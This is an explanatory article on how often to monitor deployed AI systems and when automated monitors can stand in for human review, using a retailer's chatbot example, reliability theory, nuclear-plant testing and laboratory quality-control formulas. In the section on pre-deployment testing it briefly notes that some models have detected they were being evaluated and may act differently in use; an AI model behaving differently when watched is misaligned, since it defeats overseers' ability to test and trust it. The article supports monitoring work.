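# How often to check deployed AI systems, and when automated monitors can replace human review

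## What monitoring a deployed AI system involves

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring or examining its behaviour after people have begun to use it. Operators of websites and databases have long watched for crashes and slow responses, but an AI system can also go wrong by returning a well-formed but false answer while every server runs normally. Its operators have to decide how often to check it and which checks software can do without a person. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also known as AI 800-4, lists both as open questions. It phrases the first as "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" and the second as how to balance and integrate automated and human-validated monitoring.

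The report came out of three online workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. One drew 33 people from federal agencies, another 26 outside specialists, and the largest 157 participants from a NIST consortium. Reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks, along with excerpts from 87 papers, into themes. Some participants wondered whether checks should follow a schedule or be triggered by events, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another asked where the "Goldilocks" point lies between automated testing and human red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Rao and colleagues intentionally recorded these questions without answering them. In its announcement, *New Report*, NIST described documenting challenges as the main contribution.

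An official answer may take a while. The centre has since changed its name, and the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, 2026). NIST still plans to examine how monitoring and logging should change to help with AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

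### How monitoring differs from testing and from audit

Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any measurement taken once a system is at least partly in operation. They sort it into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs reliably, how people interact with it, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what its wider effects are. The right mix of software and people probably differs across the six. Software can time a server's responses every second, but judging whether a chatbot gave sound medical advice may take a doctor.

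Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing developers do before release, happens mostly under controlled conditions. The NIST report gives several reasons why it is not enough. The same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, so a test only samples what the system might do. Real users make requests that testers did not include. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently in ordinary use. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*, reported NIST's view that benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Deployed systems, however, often face drift, a change over time in their inputs or performance.

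A tester usually has the right answers to check a system's outputs against, while the operator of a deployed system may get them months later or never. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic papers, tool websites and other sources, 15 of which named missing or late answers as an obstacle. Operators therefore rely on indirect signs of performance, such as a shift in the mix of inputs or a score from another model. Neither is conclusive. For example, outputs can get worse without any visible shift in the inputs, or stay just as good despite one.

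The line between monitoring and audit is less clear, and NIST also lists it as an open question. One workable distinction is that an audit is a bounded examination against a set standard, often by someone outside the team, and that it covers the team's own monitoring. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a scheme for scoring that monitoring. Scores range from the lowest, for a team that has not thought about monitoring, to the highest, for one that regularly uses its monitoring results, has alerts in place, and interviews users and other affected people. An auditor can use the scheme to learn whether monitoring exists and whether anyone uses it, but not to detect that the system has recently begun giving wrong answers. Monitoring is sometimes a legal duty, as it is for providers of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci,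 2026) discusses the Act alongside the NIST findings.

### One output, from log to correction

Suppose a retailer's customer-service assistant, built on a language model, answers 10,000 questions a day. On Monday morning an employee uploads a new returns policy but forgets to delete the old one from the folder the assistant draws on. That afternoon a customer asks how long she has to return a coat from the sale, and the assistant tells her sixty days, when the new policy allows fourteen.

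The retailer's software logs the question, the answer, the time, the model version and the passages the assistant retrieved from the folder. The passages matter because a poor answer can come from retrieving the wrong material or from misusing the right material. Naveed and colleagues point out that an operator cannot tell which happened without assessing retrieval and the use of the retrieved material separately.

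The exchange then goes to an automated monitor, which is software, often itself an AI model, that examines another system's inputs, outputs or actions. Here the monitor is a second language model instructed to compare each answer with the current policy and score the agreement. The coat answer scores below the retailer's threshold, so the monitor marks it as possibly faulty. The marked item, called a flag, goes into a queue.

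On Wednesday morning a supervisor opens the queue, reads the exchange and sees the mistake. This step is human review, in which a person examines outputs, actions or flags and can act on what they find. She writes to the customer and has the old policy deleted so that the same error doesn't reach people who ask later.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make the same distinction between real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, and systemic oversight, which tracks behaviour across many outputs and changes the system. In their example, software checks head scans for bleeding. A radiologist overrides a wrong result for one patient, a clinical safety officer reviews the pattern over many patients, and a committee may then restrict the software to certain groups. They also stress that overseers need the authority and means to intervene. If the retailer's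 supervisor had had no way to get the document removed, she could not have stopped the wrong answers.

The fault began with the upload, and the retailer discovered it two days later. The time from the start of a fault to its discovery is called the detection delay. The monitor flagged the coat answer within seconds, so most of the delay was the time before someone read the flag. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that organisations set targets for their average detection delay, in proportion to the risk, and review those targets periodically.

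The monitor's quality depends on two error rates. The miss rate is the share of faults it fails to detect, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items it wrongly flags. The contents of the supervisor's queue also depend on prevalence, the share of all examined items that are faulty. The table shows a day's results at two levels of prevalence for a monitor that misses 20% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers.

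| Per 10,000 answers | 1% faulty | 0.1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 100 | 10 |
| Faults flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Faults missed | 20 | 2 |
| Sound answers flagged | 495 | about 500 |
| Share of flags that are real faults | 14% | 1.6% |

The monitor is equally accurate in both columns. With prevalence *p*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are real faults is *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]. When faults are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, and the supervisor spends nearly all her time on answers that have no faults.

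She has a miss rate too. If she wrongly dismisses one in ten of the real faults in her queue, the retailer catches 72 of the 100 faults in the first column, and the combined miss rate is 28%. Gaube and colleagues likewise describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until there is enough evidence to step in. A cue may be absent, or the person may overlook or misread it.

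In practice, the retailer starts out knowing none of these numbers. Reviewing the flagged answers shows how many were false alarms, but finding the missed faults requires also reviewing some of the 9,425 unflagged answers in the first column. Naveed and colleagues therefore recommend that operators sample both flagged and unflagged cases and compare them with expert judgement, user feedback or later outcomes.

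### When a check happens and what it can stop

In a check, a person or a program examines the system or a sample of its outputs. The check interval is the time, or the number of outputs, between checks. Scheduled checks happen at set times. For example, the retailer might read 200 answers every Friday. Continuous checks, like the automated monitor's, cover outputs as the system produces them. Event-triggered checks follow a change or a warning sign, such as a new model version or a run of complaints.

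A Friday sample would have caught the fault in the coat answer four days after it began, and only if the sample happened to include a question about returns. A test of the assistant triggered by the upload could have caught it on Monday morning, before any customer had asked, but only if somebody had thought to test the assistant after a document upload. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* advises choosing among the three approaches according to the system's risk and architecture, with more frequent and more detailed monitoring where the risk is higher.

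"Continuous" may describe only part of the monitoring process. Naveed and colleagues note that one arrangement can combine continuous automated collection with scheduled human evaluation. The retailer used this arrangement, with a monitor that ran all day and a supervisor who did the reading on Wednesday. An honest answer to the workshop participant's question would have been that only the scoring was continuous.

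Monitors also differ in when they act. A blocking monitor, which the software industry often calls a guardrail, can stop an action before it takes effect. One example in the review is LlamaFirewall, which screens the traffic of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, using other software as they go). Other monitors examine the record afterwards. Blocking would have kept the sixty-day answer from the customer, but a blocking monitor has to run while she waits, and at a 5% false alarm rate it would also have held up 495 sound answers that day. A monitor that runs afterwards can take longer and compare many conversations, but the customer already has her answer by then. That is tolerable if a letter can correct the mistake, and much less so if the system has sent money or deleted files.

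People can also fill either role. Suppose the retailer lets the assistant issue refunds. An employee who approves each refund before it goes out is a blocking monitor, which engineers call a human "in the loop". An employee who supervises many refunds lets them proceed, follows the flags and totals, and steps in when something looks wrong. Engineers call this a human "on the loop".

At thirty seconds per item, 10,000 approvals take 83 hours, about a full working day for ten people. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring at scale. Gaube and colleagues worry about an illusion of control, in which an overseer is responsible for preventing harm but has no real ability to prevent it. An employee who clicks "approve" every few seconds might well be in that position.

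### How often operators check, and what they automate

The review by Naveed and colleagues is the broadest of these sources on present practice, though it covers only what people have published. From 7,186 search results, they kept 37 academic sources and 57 others, including 39 tool websites.

In their review, Naveed and colleagues sorted the sources by monitoring frequency into scheduled, real-time and hybrids of the two. Sources on generative AI, which produces text or other content, report more real-time monitoring because operators want to follow live interactions and enforce guardrails. Sources on traditional machine learning, such as statistical models that classify or forecast, favour both scheduled and real-time checks. Hybrids appear across the sources. The review gives no intervals in hours or numbers of outputs, so an operator cannot learn from it whether weekly checks are normal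 for any kind of system. Naveed and colleagues warn against treating real-time monitoring as the more mature choice. They think the right choice depends on how soon evidence arrives, how severe a failure would be, what monitoring costs and how much judgement it takes.

Their findings on automation are more specific. They divide monitoring into six stages, and the division of labour changes from one to the next.

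| Stage | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Choosing measures, baselines and thresholds | Mostly people, with some software help on baselines and thresholds |
| Observe | Collecting logs and other signals | Software, after people have helped set it up |
| Detect | Comparing signals with rules, baselines or a model's judgement | Mostly software |
| Notify | Sending alerts, reports and dashboards | Software for alerts; people have to consult the dashboards |
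| Analyse | Working out what went wrong and how much it matters | Mostly people, with some software help |
| Respond | Blocking outputs, retraining the model | Software for blocking; software and people for retraining |

The retailer's case fits the pattern. Software scored the coat answer and raised the flag, but people had chosen the threshold, and a person had to trace the fault to an old document. Difficulty tracing a fault to its cause across the parts of a system is the most common complaint, found in 31 sources, followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills, in 30. Another 19 sources describe difficulty deciding between trade-offs, including how to balance missed faults against false alarms and what share of traffic to sample. These closely resemble the two questions that NIST recorded.

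There is much less evidence on how well the automated stages work than on how common they are. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live use. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites. A vendor's page can establish that a product scores every output, but someone has to look for the failures it missed to measure its miss rate.

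Naveed and colleagues propose automating the response stage gradually. Software would first recommend actions to an operator, then carry them out with human approval, and act alone only after someone had shown that its choices were correct. Few of the tools they reviewed have the record in live use that the last step would require.

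## How the time between checks determines how long a fault lasts

An operator who checks on a schedule leaves every fault running at least until the next check. Suppose the retailer had no automated monitor and only read 200 answers every Friday afternoon. If that reading always caught the fault, the fault would last anywhere from minutes to almost seven days, depending on when it began. If it were equally likely to begin at any moment, the average detection delay would be 3.5 days, or *T*/2 for any check interval *T*. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, a textbook on the upkeep of machines, gives the same result for equipment that engineers check at regular intervals.

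Uneven spacing between checks makes the average delay longer. If a team averages one check a week but its gaps alternate between one day and thirteen days, a fault is thirteen times as likely to begin in a long gap as in a short one, and the average delay rises to 6.1 days. The choice of day also matters when faults have a known source. If most of them follow Monday's document uploads, a weekly check on Monday evening finds them days sooner than one on Friday, without adding checks.

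Checks also miss faults. Let *p* be the probability that one check catches a fault that is there, and suppose each check has the same chance whatever happened at the last one. Catching the fault then takes 1/*p* checks on average. The first comes *T*/2 after the fault begins, and each of the other 1/*p* − 1 adds a full interval:

average delay = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

| Chance that a check catches the fault | Average delay | With weekly checks |
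|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 *T* | 3.5 days |
| 80% | 0.75 *T* | 5.3 days |
| 50% | 1.5 *T* | 10.5 days |
| 20% | 4.5 *T* | 31.5 days |

The value of *p* depends partly on how many outputs the reviewer samples. The same arithmetic gives how long a broken monitor goes unnoticed, when *T* is taken as the time between monitor tests.

### The cheapest interval

Shorter intervals mean shorter faults and higher bills for checking. Let *c* be the cost of a check, λ (lambda) the average number of new faults per day, and *h* the harm a fault does for each day it lasts. Checks every *T* days cost *c*/*T* per day. If they never miss, each fault lasts *T*/2 days on average, so faults do λ*hT*/2 of harm per day. The total is

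cost per day = *c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

The total is lowest where its slope is zero, at −*c*/*T*² + λ*h*/2 = 0. Solving for *T* gives the cheapest interval:

*T*\* = √(2*c*/(λ*h*))

Suppose a check costs $500 in reviewers' time, a new fault begins every 100 days on average (λ = 0.01), and a fault costs $4,000 a day in refunds and lost customers. Then *T*\* = √(1,000/40) = 5 days.

| Check interval | Checking, per day | Harm, per day | Total, per day |
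|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $500 | $20 | $520 |
| 2.5 days | $200 | $50 | $250 |
| 5 days | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| 10 days | $50 | $200 | $250 |
| 30 days | $17 | $600 | $617 |

The estimate of the fault rate λ is usually little better than a guess. An operator who has seen three faults in a year could easily have the true rate wrong by a factor of two. But the best interval depends on the square root of λ, so even a fourfold error in λ makes the interval only twice or half as long as it should be. That adds 25% to the total cost, or $50 a day.

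The square root also limits how much a cheaper check shortens the best interval. If software cut the cost of a check a hundredfold, from $500 to $5, the best interval would shorten only tenfold, from five days to half a day. The total cost would fall to $20 a day, provided the software caught everything the reviewers had caught.

If each check catches a fault only with probability *p*, the average delay rises from *T*/2 to *T*(1/*p* − 1/2), and the cheapest interval becomes √(*c*/(λ*h*(1/*p* − 1/2))). With *p* = 0.5, the $500 check should be run about every 2.9 days, and the total rises to $346 a day. A check that never missed a fault would give the same total at a price of $1,500, so it is worth paying up to three times as much for it as for one that catches a fault half the time.

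Delay in acting on a check's findings is a separate expense. If a finding waits two days in a queue, each fault lasts two days longer, which adds $80 a day. Checking more often doesn't shorten that wait.

### The models behind the formula

The square-root formula is a simplified form of results that the mathematicians Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan worked out in the 1960s. Nakagawa (1980) credits them with schedules that minimise either of two costs. One is the expected cost up to the detection of a single failure. The other is the cost per unit of time, when a new unit replaces each failed one. With a constant fault rate and checks that never miss, minimising the first cost leads to this equation:

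*e*^(λ*T*) − λ*T* − 1 = λ*c*/*h*

For the example above, its solution is 4.96 days. The answers differ slightly because the simple formula counts new faults as beginning even while an old one is undiscovered. The effect is negligible when checks are five days apart, but at thirty days the formula overstates the harm by about 10%.

Barlow and Proschan's method also covers fault rates that change over time, for which even spacing is no longer best. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that the fault has begun by time *x*, *f*(*x*) for the corresponding density, and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for the times of the checks. Moving one check slightly later lengthens every fault that began before it, but lets the check catch a few more that begin in the extra time. At the optimum the two effects balance:

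*x*ₖ₊₁ − *x*ₖ = [*F*(*x*ₖ) − *F*(*x*ₖ₋₁)]/*f*(*x*ₖ) − *c*/*h*

The engineer picks a trial time for the first check, computes the later times in order, and tries another starting time if they don't form a sensible schedule. According to *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, the intervals between checks get shorter over time if *f* meets a condition that holds in many models of ageing equipment.

Later work made the method easier to use and relaxed its assumptions. Kaio and Osaki (1988) compared the optimal schedule with three simpler, nearly optimal ones, and worked out schedules for two kinds of inspection error. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that can fail and take time, with any pattern of failures. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* assumes that checks are frequent enough to be described by a continuous rate.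 When harm is proportional to how long a fault lasts, the best rate of checking is proportional to the square root of the current fault rate. If faults are four times as common in the week after a software release, checks that week should be twice as frequent. For operators who know nothing about the probability of failure, the same paper offers a minimax schedule, which minimizes the worst possible expected cost.

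### Whether faults become more likely with age

For much of the twentieth century, airlines assumed that equipment wears out and overhauled it at fixed ages. United Airlines collected failure data as it extended those age limits, and two of its maintenance specialists, Nowlan and Heap, published the results for the US Department of Defense in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978). They plotted how likely a component was to fail in its next stretch of operation, given that it had survived so far. The components fell into six patterns. For only 6% of components did the probability of failure begin to rise steeply at a clear age. For another 5%, it rose steadily without any such age. The remaining 89% had no wear-out zone, so an age limit could not improve their performance.

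Many complex components failed most often just after installation. Nowlan and Heap found that in many cases scheduled overhaul even raised the overall failure rate, because it returned a stable system to the period when failures were most common.

Even where an age limit reduced failures, it could cost more than it saved. One jet engine had about 552 failures per million hours of operation with no limit. A 2,000-hour limit would cut that to 416, but mechanics would also have to remove about 302 engines that had not failed. Preventing those 136 failures would therefore mean 166 more shop visits in total. Counting only direct costs, the limit would save money only if a scheduled overhaul cost less than 45% as much as a repair.

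The 89% is a share of the component types studied, but people often misquote it. Reliamag's *Rethinking Maintenance* repeats it as a share of failures, though the article's warning against applying an airline figure to haul trucks and slurry pumps is sound. Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* offers some support from outside aviation. It reports that most of the submarine components analysed showed no relationship between age and reliability, and that the Navy dropped many timed overhauls. One component's failure rate did rise with age, but so slowly that it would have taken 33 years to go from 10% to 20% a year.

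These results make a constant fault rate a reasonable first guess for a complex machine once it has settled in. They cannot establish the rate for an AI system, which has no parts that wear out but is subject to drift and to changes in its model and documents. The early failures may be more relevant to AI systems. A model upgrade or scheduled retraining replaces a system that has a track record with one that has none, so it makes sense to shorten the interval between checks afterwards and lengthen it again if they find nothing.

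### Checks that keep missing the same fault

The formula for imperfect checks assumes that each check's chance of finding the fault is independent of earlier results. In practice, a check that missed a fault on Friday may miss it the next Friday for the same reason. If the retailer's reviewer reads only conversations in English, a fault in the Spanish answers could last for years.

The problem also arises in less extreme cases. Suppose half of all faults are easy, with a 90% chance of detection at each check, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average chance is 50%, and the formula with *p* = 0.5 gives a delay of 1.5 intervals. The true average is about five intervals, because the hard faults last 9.5 intervals on average. With weekly checks, that is about 35 days instead of 10.5.

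Checking twice as often in the same way would halve the 35 days. Raising the detection rate for the hard faults from 10% to 50% would cut the 35 days to about seven, so an operator with money for extra checks may do better to add a different kind of check than to repeat the same one. The retailer could have a second reviewer read the Spanish conversations, or have one reviewer work backwards from customer complaints. To choose between more frequent checks and different ones, an operator needs to know which faults its checks miss as well as the average detection rate.

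### Harm that grows or cannot be undone

A fault may also do more harm on its tenth day than on its first, for example when other systems copy its wrong records. Suppose the total harm grows with the square of the fault's duration, and a 2.5-day fault still costs $10,000, as in the earlier example. The cheapest interval between checks then falls from five days to about 3.6, because the longest faults account for more of the damage.

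The formula can't give a useful interval when the harm is immediate and irreversible. If a fault causes an AI agent to delete a customer's archive, and the whole loss, *H*, happens at that moment, the cost per day is *c*/*T* + λ*H*. The second term no longer contains *T*, so the total keeps falling as the interval grows, and the lowest-cost policy is never to check. That is correct for the first archive, because a later check can only prevent the next deletion. To save the first archive, the operator needs a blocking monitor, or some sign of the fault that appears before the deletion.

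Sometimes a fault lies dormant before it causes an irreversible loss. If a request has a 2% chance of triggering the loss on each day the fault lasts, then with perfect checks every five days, about 5% of faults will cause a loss before anyone finds them. At 3.65 faults a year, that is about one loss every five and a half years. The operator could multiply this rate by a sum of money for each loss and put the result back into the formula, but if the loss is somebody's death, the answer will depend almost entirely on the sum chosen.

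Another option is to set a limit on the risk first and derive the interval from it. Nakagawa did this for a standby electric generator, which may fail while idle without anyone noticing. The schedule caps the probability that the generator has already failed when somebody needs it. With a constant fault rate and checks that never miss a fault, that probability is highest just before a check, when it equals 1 − *e*^(−λ*T*). For λ = 0.01 and a cap of 2%, the interval can be no longer than about two days. The calculation does not use the cost of a check, although that cost may well affect what cap people will accept.

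Nowlan and Heap similarly judged inspections for ordinary failures by whether they saved money, and inspections for failures that threatened safety by whether they minimized the likelihood of those failures. In metal fatigue, a part weakens slowly until a crack becomes visible, then faster until it breaks. To set the interval, inspectors have to know how fast the crack grows, so that they look at least once between when it becomes visible and when the part breaks.

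The interval can also shrink as the part gets worse. On one engine of the Boeing 747, mechanics inspected a set of vanes every 600 hours if the burned area was no more than half an inch across, after 200 hours if it was between half and three-quarters of an inch, and after 75 hours if it was between three-quarters of an inch and an inch. If the damage was near the leading edge, they allowed one last interval of 30 hours.

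This method needs a detectable warning and a fairly consistent time between the warning and the failure. Gradual drift in an AI system may provide both. The retailer's outdated document gave no warning, since the assistant could give the wrong answer as soon as the document was uploaded.

### Tests that cause failures

Many safety systems in nuclear power plants stand idle until an emergency, so operators test them regularly. By the 1980s there were so many tests that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to ask whether some made the plants less safe. Stello (1988), in *Staff Actions to Reduce Testing at Power*, reported that the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania had carried out 14,888 tests in 1986, more than 40 a day. The plant's operating rules required about 98% of them. Some tests caused reactor trips (sudden shutdowns), though across the industry this happened less than once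 per plant per year.

The NRC staff then reviewed the testing rules line by line. Their study, Lobel and Tjader (1992), *Improvements to Technical Specifications Surveillance Requirements*, is often called NUREG-1366. Its clearest example is the emergency diesel generator, which supplies a plant's safety systems when outside power fails. Many tests brought the engine from no load to full load within two minutes, while manufacturers sometimes recommended half an hour or more. Rapid loading could wear piston rings and cylinder liners up to 40 times as fast as normal. Analysts traced 70 of an earlier set of 585 failures, from 1979 to early 1983, to testing.

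Some plants also had to test working equipment repeatedly whenever a related part was out of service. An analysis for the Vermont Yankee plant compared daily testing of this kind with monthly testing. With daily testing, the diesel generators were unavailable about three times as much, and an emergency cooling system at least four times as much. The analysis counted time spent in tests and repairs but not the extra wear, so the true increase may have been larger. Lobel and Tjader concluded that overly frequent testing reduced safety. When one generator failed, they recommended testing the other once within eight hours, instead of every eight hours, and not at all if the plant could rule out a shared cause.

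The cost *c* of these tests was partly a safety risk. *Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals*, by Kim, Martorell and colleagues, estimates this risk for the valves that shut off a reactor's main steam lines. Each test had a 6.7% chance of disturbing the plant enough to cause or require a shutdown. The paper compares the resulting risk of damage to the reactor core with the risk from valve failures that the tests would detect. As the interval grows, the first risk falls in proportion and the second rises, as in the cost formula. The two are equal at 54 days, which is therefore also the interval with the lowest total risk. Some plants tested more often, at least one of them every two weeks. By these estimates, a two-week interval carries about twice the total risk of a 54-day one.

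Kim and colleagues also warned against stretching an interval too far based on such a curve, for example by more than a factor of two. Their calculation assumed a constant chance of a botched test, but operators who rarely perform a test are more likely to make mistakes. The finding on overtesting was also limited in scope. In its 1993 letter to reactor operators, *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements for Testing During Power Operation*, the NRC stated that most of the tests were important and that only a small fraction of the intervals warranted relaxation. Under later guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute (2007), an industry association, plants can set most test frequencies themselves by an approved method, but their licences still specify how to test.

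Reading an AI system's logs does not wear the system out, but a test on the live system can do harm if it creates false orders or slows down real users. Checks also take staff time, a concern the nuclear regulator took seriously. Stello noted that many failures found in tests came from dirt, loose parts and other defects that maintenance should have corrected earlier. Tests could limit how long such failures lasted, but better maintenance would prevent some of them. For the retailer, a rule that nobody uploads a policy without removing the old one might help more than a second weekly check.

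### Counting outputs instead of days

Medical laboratories face a problem much like that of an AI operator. Westgard, Bayat and Westgard (2018) explain in *Analytical Sigma metrics* that a technician cannot tell from a patient's test result alone whether it is correct. Laboratories therefore run control specimens with known values through the same analyser. US rules require them to do this at least once on each day of testing, according to Parvin, Yundt-Pacheco and Williams in *Frequency of QC Testing* (QC stands for quality control). Westgard QC's *Chronic Questions on QC Frequency* notes that this minimum is the same whether a laboratory has 20 samples a day or 10,000.

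In 2008 the statistician Curtis Parvin published a model that measures the interval between checks by the number of patient samples tested. *The impact of QC frequency on patient results* (Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin, 2008) introduces the model with two laboratories that run controls every morning. One tests 100 patients a day and the other tests 200. If an analyser breaks down at midday, the first laboratory produces 50 bad results before the next check and the second produces 100. When a fault spoils every result and the laboratory releases each result immediately, the average number of bad results is half the number of patients tested between checks. This is the *T*/2 rule with patients in place of days.

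Converting a fault's duration into a number of answers matters for the retailer too. At 10,000 answers a day, a fault that lasts 3.5 days covers 35,000 answers. If it affects one question in a hundred, 350 answers will be wrong. If traffic tripled before Christmas and the Friday check stayed weekly, the average fault would produce 1,050 wrong answers. In the cost formula, *h* would triple, and the cheapest interval would be about 40% shorter.

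Parvin's model also accounts for the size of the fault. The expected number of unacceptable results is how much the fault raises the chance that a result is unacceptable, multiplied by the average number of results the laboratory reports while the fault lasts. A tiny shift in the analyser may go unnoticed for a long time but spoils few results, while a large shift spoils nearly every result until the next control specimen reveals it.

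If the laboratory also holds back results until that control has passed, a large shift harms nobody, and medium-sized shifts do the most harm. In one example, with an allowable error of 10% and a check every 50 patients, a shift of 4.7% caused the greatest expected harm. A laboratory can design its checks for that worst case, for instance by requiring that a fault of any size lead to fewer than one unacceptable result on average. An operator of an AI system could likewise hold back a batch of overnight reports until a check had passed, but could not do this with answers in a live chat.

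Under that goal, measurement quality has a large effect on the interval. In Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin's example, a laboratory that uses two control specimens per check and accepts a 1% chance of a false rejection can test 57 patients between checks. Reducing the analyser's random variation by about 15% raises that to 394.

Costa-Pallaruelo, García-Osuna and colleagues (2025), in *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories*, applied the approach to 35 kinds of test in a Barcelona hospital. The maximum number of patient samples between checks ranged from 12 to 100. They used a strict check when starting up an analyser, when errors are most likely, and a less strict one with fewer false alarms during the day. Two general plans eventually covered most tests, but ten tests needed stricter plans. The study shows that a busy laboratory can adopt such a schedule, but it does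 not compare the number of wrong results before and after. The underlying model also assumes normally distributed errors and steady performance, and Costa-Pallaruelo and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may not always hold. For the least precise tests, no start-up rule they considered reached a 90% chance of detecting an important error, so they concluded that the laboratory had to improve the tests themselves.

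A good record can also justify fewer checks. *Estimation of the Optimal Statistical Quality Control Sampling Time Intervals* describes a US recommendation that let laboratories move from daily controls to weekly or monthly ones after a successful trial period. To qualify for monthly controls, an analyser needed a built-in monitor to catch failures between controls. That monitor could also fail, and a laboratory relying on it might not find out for a month.

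## How many outputs a check must examine

A well-timed check can still reveal little, because the reviewer reads only a sample. The retailer's assistant gives about 70,000 answers a week, and the Friday reviewer reads 200 of them. Suppose 1% of all answers contain a certain fault. If she picks answers at random, the chance that none of the 200 contains the fault is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, so she sees at least one example in 87% of weeks. Reading 300 answers would raise that to 95%.

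### What a clean sample rules out

A reviewer who finds nothing will want to know how common the fault could still be. The usual answer is the highest fault rate *p* that would leave a 5% chance of a clean sample of *n* outputs:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

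| Answers read | Chance of seeing a 1% fault | Upper bound if none is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 87% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

If a team reads ten answers one morning and finds no errors, one in four of the system's answers could still be wrong. Small daily samples become useful when the team adds them up. By the delay formula for imperfect checks, a team that reads 30 answers a day finds the 1% fault after 3.3 days on average, while a team that reads 210 once a week takes 4.5 days. Fifteen clean Friday checks add up to 3,000 clean answers and lower the bound to 0.1%, provided nothing changed in those weeks. The count has to start again after a model upgrade.

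The bound also assumes that the reviewer picks answers at random and recognises every fault. If she overlooks 30% of faults, 300 clean answers count as only 210, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.4%.

Very rare harms require impractically large samples. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs less than once in a million answers, the retailer would need to check three million answers and find no examples. The assistant takes 300 days to produce that many, and a person spending thirty seconds on each would need 25,000 hours to read them. At a rate of one in a million, a service that gives 100 million answers a day would cause the harm about 100 times a day, but a random sample of 200 answers would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of including an example.

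An automated monitor makes examples of the harm easier to find, but the rule of three still applies to the answers it doesn't flag.

### Mistaking noise for change

So far, a single faulty answer has been enough to reveal a fault. But most AI systems always make some errors, so the operator needs to know whether there are more than usual. Suppose 1% of answers are normally wrong and a fault doubles that to 2%. In a sample of 200, the reviewer would expect two wrong answers without the fault and four with it. If she raised an alarm at four, she would raise a false one about every seven weeks and still miss the doubling 43% of the time. To get a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, she would need to read about 1,200 answers per check.

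Doctors have the same difficulty with cholesterol. *Monitoring Cholesterol Levels* (Glasziou, Irwig and colleagues, 2008) analysed repeated tests from a trial in which 9,014 patients with heart disease took either pravastatin or a placebo. Short-term biological fluctuation and laboratory error made a single reading vary by about 7%, a standard deviation of 0.40 mmol/L, while the average level in the treated group rose by only about 0.03 mmol/L a year.

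They then calculated what would happen if doctors retested patients whose true level had settled at 4.5 mmol/L and treated any reading above 5.0 as a warning. After one year, 14% of all tests would be false positives and 0.87% true positives, or about 16 false warnings for each correct one. After three years there would be 1.6 false warnings for each correct one, and after five years about one, because more patients' true levels would by then have crossed the threshold. For patients who started at 4.0, there would still be ten false warnings for each correct one after three years.

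Glasziou and colleagues concluded that patients who keep taking their medicine might need a test only every three to five years, while some guidelines recommended at least one a year. They acknowledged that the study covered only one drug, and that doctors might want earlier tests to find out whether patients were taking it. Their finding also depends on patients' readings changing slowly. A fault in an AI system can appear overnight, so an operator who simply tested less often would avoid some false alarms but take longer to detect faults. The operator can instead keep the frequent checks and set a rule for how much evidence justifies a reaction. Similarly, Glasziou and colleagues thought a single high reading might warrant a repeat test within a few weeks.

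### The Shewhart chart

Factories have used such rules since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the control chart. Suppose the retailer's reviewer now reads 200 answers every day and counts all flaws, including small ones such as a missing link. She sets up the chart as follows:

1. She collects results from a period when the assistant was working normally. On average, 5% of answers had a flaw, or 10 in each sample of 200.
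2. She calculates how much the count varies by chance. Its standard deviation is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1.
3. She draws control limits three standard deviations either side of the average, at 0.8 and 19.2.
4. Each day she plots the new count. If it is 20 or more, or zero, she investigates. (A count of zero might mean that somebody has stopped reading carefully.)

When a healthy process's results follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them fall outside the limits by chance, or about one false alarm in 370 checks. The exact calculation for this example gives nearly the same figure. With daily checks, the reviewer gets a false alarm about once a year. With hourly checks of equally large samples, she would get one about every 15 days. Widening the limits to about 3.9 standard deviations would bring the rate back to one a year, but each check would then be less likely to catch a real fault.

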